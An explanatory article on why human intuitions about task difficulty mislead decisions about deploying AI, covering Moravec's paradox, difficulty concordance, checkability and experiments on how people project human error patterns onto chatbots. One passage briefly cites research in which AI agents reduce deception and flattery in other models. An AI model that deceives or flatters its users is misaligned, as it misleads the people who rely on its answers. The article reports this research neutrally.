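# Human intuitions about task difficulty and how they mislead AI deployment

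## What it means for a task to be hard for a person or for a machine

People deciding which work to give to an artificial intelligence (AI) system need some idea of what it will get wrong. The obvious approach is to judge by how hard a task is for humans, so a task that nearly every adult can do looks safe to hand over, and one that experts fail at looks risky. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied how well human difficulty predicts AI errors, because these judgments may affect where a company releases a system first, which conditions it lets the system run in, and where it has people check the output.

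People's sense of what is difficult can be a badly wrong guide to what is difficult for a machine. AI systems have produced formally verified results on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had struggled with for generations. Yet *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) from several companies gave the wrong answer when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those in front had no steam rising from them (the answer is four). The comparison is a little unfair, since the mathematics took far more computation than a chat reply, but no person would expect the mugs to be difficult. Roboticists noticed decades ago that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, and they call this Moravec's paradox.

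### Three meanings of "hard"

Someone who calls a task hard may mean that people expect to fail at it, that people do fail at it, or that a machine fails at it.

Perceived difficulty is how hard people expect a task to be. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, measured it as the percentage of average people whom their participants expected to fail. The participants were 189 residents of the US and the UK, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). To cover thousands of questions, Zhou and colleagues looked for a countable feature that tracked these expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and fitted a curve to predict the expected failure rate from it. The curve gives 18 for unscrambling "efe", 50 for "ngiotuq" and 97 for a jumble of sixteen letters. Most of the participants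 were not experts, so a chemist may have little trouble with a chemistry question that scores close to 100.

Measured human difficulty is the share of people who fail a task, or the time a skilled person needs for it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured the share who fail by giving 414 school mathematics problems to paid online participants and counting the wrong answers to each. Time suits longer work such as programming, where a competent person rarely fails but may need several hours. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete as a gauge of progress, and reports that this length doubles roughly every seven months in software engineering.

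A task's difficulty can look different depending on whether it is measured by how often people fail or by how long they take. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), three people traced ropes through tangles and counted matching scraps of fabric in 85 images. They got 96.1% right, taking about 34 seconds per image. These tasks are very easy by failure rate, but people can't do them at a glance.

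Asking a language model how hard people will find a question would be cheaper, but so far it works poorly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), the rank correlation between a model's estimates and real human difficulty was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, where 1 means perfect agreement. The models' estimates were closer to one another than to the measured human difficulty.

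Machine difficulty is how often a given AI system fails a task over repeated attempts. One attempt is not enough because language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer and then a wrong one. If a model answers correctly with probability p, independently each time, it succeeds at least once in four tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴ and all four times with probability p⁴. When p is 0.9, these are 99.99% and 66%. The model would look nearly perfect on a benchmark that requires only one success in four tries, but would be unusable for a business that needs the right answer every time.

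Kelly and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built their exam around this gap. It has 544 elementary questions in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but when a model got credit for a family only if it answered every variant correctly in all four runs, the average fell to 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that was right 97% of the time and made errors at random would get credit for only about 61% of the families, because each one requires sixteen correct answers. The models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated on particular questions. It is therefore reasonable to call some tasks hard for a machine, rather than attribute all its errors to chance.

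However, these scores don't measure the failure rate on ordinary easy work. Kelly and colleagues were collecting weak spots, so they kept a starting question only if at least one of five test models had failed it at least once and a failure would look absurd.

Machine difficulty also depends on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that passes a model its inputs and keeps its notes), as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% of the rope-and-fabric images unaided, and 50.6% when Zhang and colleagues let it write and run its own image-processing code, which took about 14 minutes per image.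 A claim that AI can't do a task is therefore incomplete without the model and set-up.

A single average score hides all of this. On the school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right and the human participants got 67%. A manager who saw only those two numbers would give the model every problem. But Dreyfuss and Raux found that the model did worse than people on the problems people found easy, and that its results did not correlate with how hard people found the problems. Today's models are much stronger, but an average can still hide this kind of pattern. A system that succeeds at tasks people find hard and fails at tasks they find easy is usually called jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its users can't tell where it is reliable.

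*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares people and language models as graders of written summaries. Close agreement between the two groups on which summaries are good can hide differences over which ones are hard to grade.

### Difficulty concordance

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a system's errors fall on the tasks that people find hard. The term comes from Zhou and colleagues and covers two claims that are easily confused. The first is that errors become more common as tasks get harder for people. The second is that the system makes almost no errors within some range of tasks that people find easy, called the safe low-difficulty region.

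The invented figures below show why the distinction matters. Both systems take the same test, which has equal numbers of tasks in each band.

| Share of people who fail the task | Errors, system A | Errors, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0% | 8% |
| 20–40% | 2% | 12% |
| 40–60% | 10% | 18% |
| 60–80% | 28% | 26% |
| 80–100% | 60% | 36% |
| Average | 20% | 20% |

Errors rise with human difficulty in both columns, and the averages are identical. But only system A has a safe region, so its owner can let it work alone on the easiest tasks and send the others to people. Human difficulty still helps predict system B's errors, but no task is easy enough for B to do unsupervised.

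This is worse in practice because most routine work is easy. If system B handles 9,000 tasks from the easiest band and 1,000 from the hardest, it makes 720 errors on the easy tasks and 360 on the hard ones. A supervisor who checks only the hard tasks because errors are more frequent there misses two thirds of all errors.

Zhou and colleagues found roughly the pattern of system B in language models released between 2020 and 2023. Human difficulty predicted errors well, yet with few exceptions the models still failed on some of the simplest questions. These results don't settle whether the same holds for current models, and finding out takes a lot of testing. A modest sample can reveal a correlation, but confirming a safe region takes a larger one, because a system that makes no errors in 300 tries could still have a true error rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Someone also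 has to decide what "almost no errors" means, which depends on how serious an error would be.

### Stakes and ease of checking

A task's difficulty is how often it goes wrong, which is separate from its stakes, meaning how much harm follows when it does. Copying a drug dose from one chart to another is very easy, but a misplaced decimal point can kill the patient. Solving a cryptic crossword is much harder, though a wrong answer does no harm.

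Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who could never unscramble sixteen letters can confirm a proposed answer in seconds. But when Zhou and colleagues asked their models to name the largest city less than 98 km from Altea, in Spain, checking the one-word answer took about as much work as finding it. When they asked people to judge the models' answers, people reliably caught errors only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams. They consider a region of easy tasks safe if either the model makes no errors there or people spot the ones it makes. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) similarly holds that developers should aim to make failures detectable and interpretable by people, as well as less frequent.

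A decision to delegate depends on the error rate, the share of errors that the checker misses, and the cost of each missed error. Leaving aside the cost of checking, the expected loss per case is the product of the three. An easy task with a 1% error rate, where half the errors are missed and each missed error costs $1,000, has an expected loss of $5. A hard task with a 30% error rate, where the checker catches 95% of errors and each missed error costs $10, has an expected loss of 15 cents. The hard task is much better to delegate, which nobody could tell from difficulty alone.

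### Three deployment choices

Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, usually from conditions thought easy to conditions thought hard. A developer might start with a few users or a few streets, and widen the release if the results are good. The order of the steps reflects a guess about where the system will fail.

The operational envelope is the set of conditions in which a developer or regulator allows a system to operate. In automated driving, engineers call it the operational design domain (ODD), and it may specify types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The system should hand control to a person or stop when it is outside the envelope.

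Human oversight means people check, correct or stop a system's work. They can rarely look at everything, so someone has to choose which cases they see. One way is deferral, a rule that sends some cases, such as those that look difficult, from the machine to a person.

### The argument in four steps

The claim that intuitions about difficulty distort the use of AI is really a chain of claims:

1. People predict machine performance from human difficulty.
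2. Machine difficulty departs from human difficulty in ways that matter.
3. Deployment choices rest on such predictions.
4. So those choices are distorted.

Each step could fail without the others. Experiments could refute the psychological claim that people predict a machine's performance from how hard tasks are for humans, a habit Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. The claim would be doubtful if people's forecasts for a machine stayed the same as tasks got harder for humans, or if a little experience with a system were enough to replace the habit with an accurate picture of the system's abilities.

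The claim that machine difficulty differs from human difficulty is the one most vulnerable to progress in AI. It would count heavily against the claim if a current system doing real work were shown to be reliable on all tasks within some range that people find easy. So would a steady closing of the known gaps, and some are closing. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday reasoning questions on which nine people averaged 83.7%, was once advertised as a test on which people beat every model tested, but its makers have since struck out that statement. Evidence is also needed that the difference matters in practice. If the remaining failures all involved things like steaming mugs and tangled ropes, and no task that anyone wanted to automate, the difference would be real but of little practical interest. Zhang and colleagues argue that the failures extend to useful work, because radiologists and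 factory inspectors also scan, trace and compare, but their test images were synthetic.

Organisations may not base their deployment choices on these predictions. A company might decide its order of release by measured failure rates. It might equally go by cost, law, liability or customer demand, and then its managers' intuitions about difficulty could be quite wrong without doing damage. Internal records and published safety cases would be the best evidence of how a company decided, better than the reasons it gives publicly afterwards.

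The conclusion could be false even if the other three claims are true. Starting with cases that people find easy may be sensible for reasons unrelated to machine difficulty, for instance because errors there do little harm or people notice them quickly. Testing may also correct a bad guess about difficulty before it does harm. Good evidence of distortion would be cases where a developer released a system too early into conditions that only looked easy, held it back from hard-looking work that it did well, or assigned human checkers where the errors weren't. The claim would be much weaker if releasing systems in order of human difficulty caused no more harm, and lost no more benefit, than releasing them in order of their measured error rates.

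## Why machines find different tasks hard

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that programs could already match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Similarly, engineers who want a robot to beat a chess grandmaster will find it easier to make the robot choose good moves than to make it pick up the pieces.

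Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving are the product of about a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. So people see and walk without noticing the effort, but labour over long division. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it seems difficult only because humans haven't mastered it yet. If he was right, the effort a task takes people depends on how well evolution prepared them for it, so it is a poor measure of how much computation the task needs.

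The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the idea its best-known wording in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he wrote that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He predicted that machines would threaten stock analysts and petrochemical engineers, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. That forecast assumes that jobs harder for people are easier to automate, and it has held up only in part. For example, Pinker listed answering a question among the tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, and chatbots are now built to do it.

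### The selection objection

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a sample of tasks, a measure of how hard each one is for people and for AI, and a graph of one against the other. The sample is hard to choose. Researchers discuss the tasks on which people and machines differ, because those make good tests or useful products, and ignore the rest. The examples below are Narayanan's.

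| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Playing tic-tac-toe, measuring an image's brightness | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, identifying hit songs |

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 45 are easy for both people and AI, 45 are hard for both, 5 are easy only for people, and 5 are easy only for AI. Human difficulty then predicts machine difficulty correctly 90% of the time, and the correlation is 0.8. But if researchers discuss all ten mismatches and only one task from each of the two matching groups, the correlation among the discussed tasks is −0.67. An earlier essay, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, attributes the paradox to a related habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

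Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs reason well only where someone has specified all the rules, and they quickly go wrong in the real world. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that engineers could build without the common sense it depends on. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. The paradox did not predict that breakthrough, even though most of the scientific ideas behind it were older than Moravec's book.

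I think this is fatal to the paradox as a general law.

The objection doesn't remove the individual mismatches, though, and those matter to someone deciding whether to hand over a particular job. A long list of tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as tic-tac-toe, is little help with that decision, because nobody needs a language model to do them. And if every box contains endless tasks, the correlation between human and AI difficulty across all tasks has no definite value, so nobody can claim that human difficulty is a good guide in general either. Tasks also move between boxes. When Narayanan's essay appeared, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859, was hard for both people and AI. By the end of November, AI had proved it.

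In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared human completion times with the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, mostly software work, from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI. Tasks that took humans longer were generally harder for the AI systems, which is the reverse of Moravec's pattern. But difficulty barely changed for tasks that took humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. A manager who gave an AI system the three-minute jobs and kept the half-hour ones for staff would therefore gain very little reliability. The AI systems were much less reliable on five-hour tasks than on 30-minute ones. METR chose these tasks, so the results may differ for other kinds of work.

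### Patterns that are rare in the training data

Moravec was thinking of programs that engineers wrote by hand. Developers train today's language models to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and this training creates its own mismatches between what is hard for the models and what is hard for people.

One reason machines and people find different tasks hard is that models learn common patterns better than rare ones. McCoy and colleagues showed this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden sentence was a likely one, and 13% when it was unlikely. A patient person applying the same rule letter by letter would get the right answer either way. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures don't describe current models, but developers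 still begin by training models to predict text.

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect across languages. The researchers used the Wug Test, which linguists designed to test whether children can apply grammatical rules to words they have never heard. For example, a participant who is shown one "glorp" has to give the plural, "glorps". The researchers wrote 30 such items for each of four languages and gave them to 40 native speakers per language and to six models, including GPT-4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek.

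The models were about as accurate as people overall, but they did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. Pantelidou and colleagues conclude that the size of a language's community, their stand-in for the amount of training text, matters more than the complexity of its grammar. If so, community size affects how hard plurals are for the models, but makes no difference to native speakers of these languages, who all find their own plurals easy.

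The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Both explanations put English first and Spanish second, and they differ only on whether Greek or Catalan comes last. The researchers had no figures for the training data, and they note that Catalan has an unusually strong online presence for a language with about 8 million speakers. They also cite an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5 did better in German than in English, although English has simpler plurals and far more text.

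Rarity is also less of an obstacle than it was. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and it used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (凤凰网, 2026). Developers can train on public games and similar ones, so this isn't a pure test of novelty. Still, a model that could only repeat common patterns would not get close to that score.

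### Letters, images and time

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a number. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate how many r's the word has, so the model has to learn spelling indirectly, for instance from texts that spell words out.

Encoding text in chunks rather than single letters made some very easy tasks hard for language models. When Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they asked it to restore words written backwards. It got fewer than 1% right, even after seeing worked examples. It got 67% right when the words instead had a punctuation mark or space between the letters, which forces the software to encode the letters more or less separately. Modern models can avoid the problem by writing a one-line program that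 reverses the word, so whether a current system fails may depend on whether its owner has switched on the tool for running code.

Images raise a similar problem. A person tracing a rope through a tangle follows it with their eyes and looks again when they lose their place, but a model usually works from a single encoding of the whole picture. This would explain why Claude Fable 5 did so much better on the rope-and-fabric puzzles once it could write code to re-examine the image.

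Working through code also made the model far slower than a person. That delay doesn't matter for a folder of photographs, but it rules the model out for a robotaxi approaching road works. Even in office work, an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, as in the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, can miss anything that appears and disappears between them. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, because its games change only when the player moves. A system can therefore do a task very well with unlimited time but fail at it in real time. People rarely have to make this distinction about easy tasks, since they do them quickly.

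### Missing context inside organisations

Some tasks are easy only for someone who already works in the right place. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, give the example of a human resources employee who has to determine the official start date of some staff after a merger. Working out the date is trivial once the facts are known. But the facts may be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and several former employees, and some may conflict or be confidential.

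Barres and colleagues call this organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when the worker has the goal, the information and the authority to act. The two vary independently. Solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification is technically hard but organisationally simple, and the merger task is the opposite.

Organisational difficulty affects people too, and a new employee might struggle with the merger task as much as an AI agent would. The mismatch arises because the person judging the task is usually an experienced colleague who knows whom to ask and no longer notices that the task requires this knowledge. Narayanan made a related point about radiology in a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. As far as Narayanan can tell, nobody has identified a task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists keeps growing, so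 a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

Barres and colleagues reviewed 522 prominent AI benchmarks and found that only 118 (23%) claim to cover any of six organisational features, such as divided authority or scattered information. Almost none covered work with colleagues. This is evidence about what researchers measure and doesn't establish how often AI agents fail at such work. Two of the four authors are at Mercor, which sells evaluations and training data to AI developers and so stands to gain from demand for new benchmarks.

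Some evidence, mostly anecdotal, suggests that the problem is real. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed user reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. He concluded that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

### Whether success can be checked

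After a language model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works best when a program can score the attempts quickly and accurately. A program can run code against tests or compare a sum with the right answer, but it cannot pick out the good ones from a million legal arguments. Narayanan suggests that the lack of such scoring programs, rather than anything in human evolution, may be what limits machine reasoning.

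A checker also helps after training, because it lets a system keep trying. An approach that works one time in a thousand has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 independent attempts, and the checker picks out the attempt that worked. Without a checker, the system would have no way to choose among its 5,000 answers.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this explanation well. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names Anthropic's model Claude as its source. Neither the problem's difficulty for humans nor the frequency of the answer in the training data, which contained no valid proof, would have predicted this success. The proof is evidence of what a system can do with a checker and many attempts, but not of a low failure rate, because one success doesn't show how many other famous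 problems AI has attempted without result.

Research judgement is also hard for people, but it has no such checker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers had scored 135 proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. Other researchers' scores agreed with that choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

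Part of the failure was superficial. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

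TASTE is an imperfect measure of good judgement. It scores answers against a researcher's preference, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussions, and at that stage their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. The test is also small, so Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

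The contrast with measurable work in the same field is still striking. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents looked for training methods to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in other models. Each attempt was scored on public benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers.

Other experiments suggest that what matters is whether the model gets feedback, and that research judgement is not beyond machines in general:

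- In *Tampered ML*, by Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), models had to tell a sound experiment from a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 5 got 77.9% right, where guessing would get about 25%, because an answer counted only if the model gave it in both orders. Here there is a definite mistake to find.
- *TasteVal* (2026) let models design experiments and see the results as they went along. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts.
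- In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed five experiments each and chose the best before seeing any results. There was no evidence that their choice was better than whichever experiment they had written down first.

The most direct way to test this explanation is to supply the missing feedback. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the best ready-made scoring models did little better than chance at predicting which research ideas scientists would prefer. The researchers then trained a fairly small model on scientists' own ratings. In biology, its accuracy was 69% for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for the probability of success, higher than the rate at which the scientists agreed with one another. The model learned to predict opinions, which are easier to collect than evidence of which ideas turn out to be right, since that evidence can take years to arrive.

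Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan believe there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their own trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by AI agents. METR's latest tests also suggest a gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

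These results show a gap, but measurements over time conflict on whether it is growing. Scores on TASTE barely moved during a year in which AI went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites an analysis in which AI's skill at directing experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025. In Hall and Myers's own test, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. AI therefore seems to be quickly mastering some parts of open-ended work while hardly improving at others, though both are hard for people.

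## How people carry human difficulty over to machines

Few people who use AI know how it divides text into tokens, or which tasks its developers could score automatically during training. They still have to guess what it will get wrong, often after seeing only a few of its answers. Dreyfuss and Raux, two economists, think people base these guesses on what they know about other people. The February 2025 version of their paper, *Human Learning about AI*, contains a mathematical model of this human projection, two online experiments and a field experiment with a parenting chatbot.

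### The ability model

A teacher who sees a pupil get 7 × 8 wrong won't expect much of the pupil's calculus. If the pupil solves a calculus problem, the teacher will assume that the pupil can multiply. Both judgments rest on what Dreyfuss and Raux call the ability model, which assumes that each person has a single level of ability in a subject and each task has a single level of difficulty. In this model, the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Exam designers use models of this kind to score standardised tests.

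The ability model also assumes that as tasks get harder, success rates fall for everyone, but proportionally less for able people. A success on a hard task is therefore a strong sign of high ability. Weak people fail more often than able people at every level of difficulty, and the ratio between their failure rates is largest on easy tasks, so a failure on an easy task is a strong sign of low ability.

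An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent passes 70% and 20%. The agent then fails an easy task. Strong agents do this 5% of the time and weak agents 30% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the probability that this agent is strong:

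(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.14

The same calculation for the other possible results gives the figures below. The last column is the chance that the agent will pass a hard task next.

| Result | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Belief that the agent is strong | Expected success on a hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% | 40% |
| Easy failure | 5% | 30% | 14% | 26% |
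| Hard failure | 40% | 80% | 33% | 33% |
| Easy success | 95% | 70% | 58% | 43% |
| Hard success | 60% | 20% | 75% | 50% |

This reasoning is sound for an agent that fits the ability model, but not for a machine whose success is unrelated to human difficulty. A good version of such a machine might pass 90% of tasks of every kind, and a poor version 60%. One failure would then lower the belief that the machine is the good version from 50% to 20%, whether people find the failed task easy or hard. An observer who applied the ability model would think worse of the machine after a failure on an easy task than after one on a hard task, although both failures are equally strong evidence against it. The observer would also wrongly expect the machine to do better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

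Dreyfuss and Raux allow for people who know something about the machine. In their model, the difficulty that a person perceives is a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The weight λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. The derivation assumes that a person starts from human difficulty as a best guess and then corrects it with a vague impression of what is hard for the machine. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ is. Someone who knows nothing about a machine has only the starting guess, so some projection is reasonable.

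People assume a single level of ability only within a subject area. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which people used a model's performance in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not its knowledge of literature.

### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed a machine whose errors didn't depend on how difficult people found a problem. ChatGPT 3.5 met this requirement, at least on their school mathematics problems. People's success rate fell from about 95% on the easiest tenth of the problems to about 21% on the hardest tenth, while ChatGPT failed around a fifth at every level of difficulty.

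Researchers asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and gave the probability that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got each one right, with a bonus for accurate predictions. Neither group's instructions mentioned the other group, so nothing prompted participants to compare AI with people. Raux registered the study's main predictions in *Human learning about AI performance* (2023) the day before the experiment was due to start.

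On average, both groups were nearly right. They expected a person to succeed 64% of the time and ChatGPT 80% of the time, and the true figures were 67% and 82%. But they misjudged where ChatGPT would fail. For each additional percentage point of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimates by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Its real success rate was roughly level, so they trusted it too much with easy problems and too little with hard ones.

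The slope for ChatGPT is half the slope for people. Dreyfuss and Raux think this is partly because participants considered machines better at mathematics in general, so the gap may overstate how much participants doubted that human difficulty carries over to ChatGPT. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, they found a slope for people of −0.35, very close to the one for ChatGPT. Perhaps people predict ChatGPT's performance much as they would predict that of an unusually good student.

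Participants' predictions explained 39% of the variation in how people did on the problems and only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the human result for each problem is an average over about 40 people, while ChatGPT answered each problem once, and single answers are harder to predict than averages.

In the last part of the experiment, participants predicted the result on a hard problem, learned how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem, and then predicted again. The ability model implies that successes on hard problems should raise expectations most and failures on easy problems should lower them most, and both effects appeared. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a success on a problem that 80% of people fail raised expectations of ChatGPT about 11 points more than a success on a problem that 10% fail. After failures,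 the same gap in difficulty made a difference of only about 5 points.

One explanation they offer for the weaker effect is that people also judge by resemblance, so a failure on an easy problem may seem less relevant to a hard one. Participants did not predict performance on easy problems in this part of the experiment, because those expectations were already above 90% and had little room to rise. The experiment therefore does not show how much failure on an easy task lowers expectations for other easy tasks, which is what a manager handing over routine work would most want to know.

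Dreyfuss and Raux's finding is about people, who expected ChatGPT 3.5 to do worse on problems that humans find harder, though its success rate stayed flat. They don't present that flat success rate as a general fact about AI, and ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations out of date. Other systems did do worse as human difficulty rose. On the same problems, the success rate of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, fell by about 0.3 points for each additional point of human difficulty, close to the decline participants expected of ChatGPT. Anyone with the same expectations of Bard would have been too optimistic about its overall score, but about right on how much worse it would do on hard problems.

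For this reason, Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A person could learn about a machine one task at a time, without assuming that tasks have anything in common, but this would take far more evidence and might delay useful adoption. Projection lets people draw conclusions from a few answers. It does the most damage when they keep relying on it despite plenty of contrary evidence.

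### Why people adopt AI for everything or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux asked whether experience would correct the habit. They modelled a firm that has two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard, and can give each kind to people or to AI. The firm knows how able people are and infers AI's ability from the results it sees. They looked for equilibria, where the firm's choice is the best one given its belief about AI, and its belief is the one that best fits the results of that choice, so the firm has no reason to change either.

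The success rates from their second experiment show how the argument runs. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and AI solved 66% of both. With ten problems of each kind, the firm could expect these results:

| Choice | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI does only the easy problems | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
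| AI does only the hard problems | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI does everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |

The best choice is to give AI only the hard problems. Suppose the firm starts there and projects fully (λ = 1). It sees AI solve 66% of these problems while people solve 23%, and concludes that AI is more able than people. In the ability model, a more able agent is better at everything, so the firm gives AI the easy problems too. If AI had done worse than people on the hard problems, the firm would have concluded that AI was less able and stopped using it. Partial adoption is therefore never an equilibrium under full projection, even when it is the most profitable choice.

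Once AI starts on the easy problems, it does worse on them than the firm predicted, but it does better than predicted on the hard ones. The firm has only one number for AI's ability, so it picks the value that best fits both sets of results. In the simplest exam-scoring model, that value depends only on the total score, and AI's total is higher than people's, so the firm doesn't notice its mistake and keeps giving AI every problem.

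Using no AI is always an equilibrium, because a firm that thinks AI is useless never tries it and so never sees evidence to the contrary. Dreyfuss and Raux also found that, as AI improves, a firm that projects human difficulty onto AI adopts it later than it should, because the firm ignores the period when AI is better than people at only one kind of task. When the firm does adopt AI, it hands over both kinds of task, including the one that people still do better.

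They then had 117 people play the part of the firm. Each participant assigned each of 60 problems, half of them easy and half hard, to a person or an AI, and then saw whether the choice had succeeded. At the end they chose the person or the AI for ten more problems of each kind. For about half the participants, the AI was called Morgan. It had a human-like logo, its sample answers appeared gradually as if someone were typing, and the instructions described it in the active voice. The rest were given a "black box", which the instructions described in the passive voice with no reference to anything human. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the human-like version to encourage projection.

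In the final decision, 34% of participants gave everything to Morgan, but only 15% gave everything to the black box. With Morgan, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% with the black box. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that the human-like style of products such as ChatGPT and Claude can backfire because it makes people trust AI more but also leads them to expect human patterns of error.

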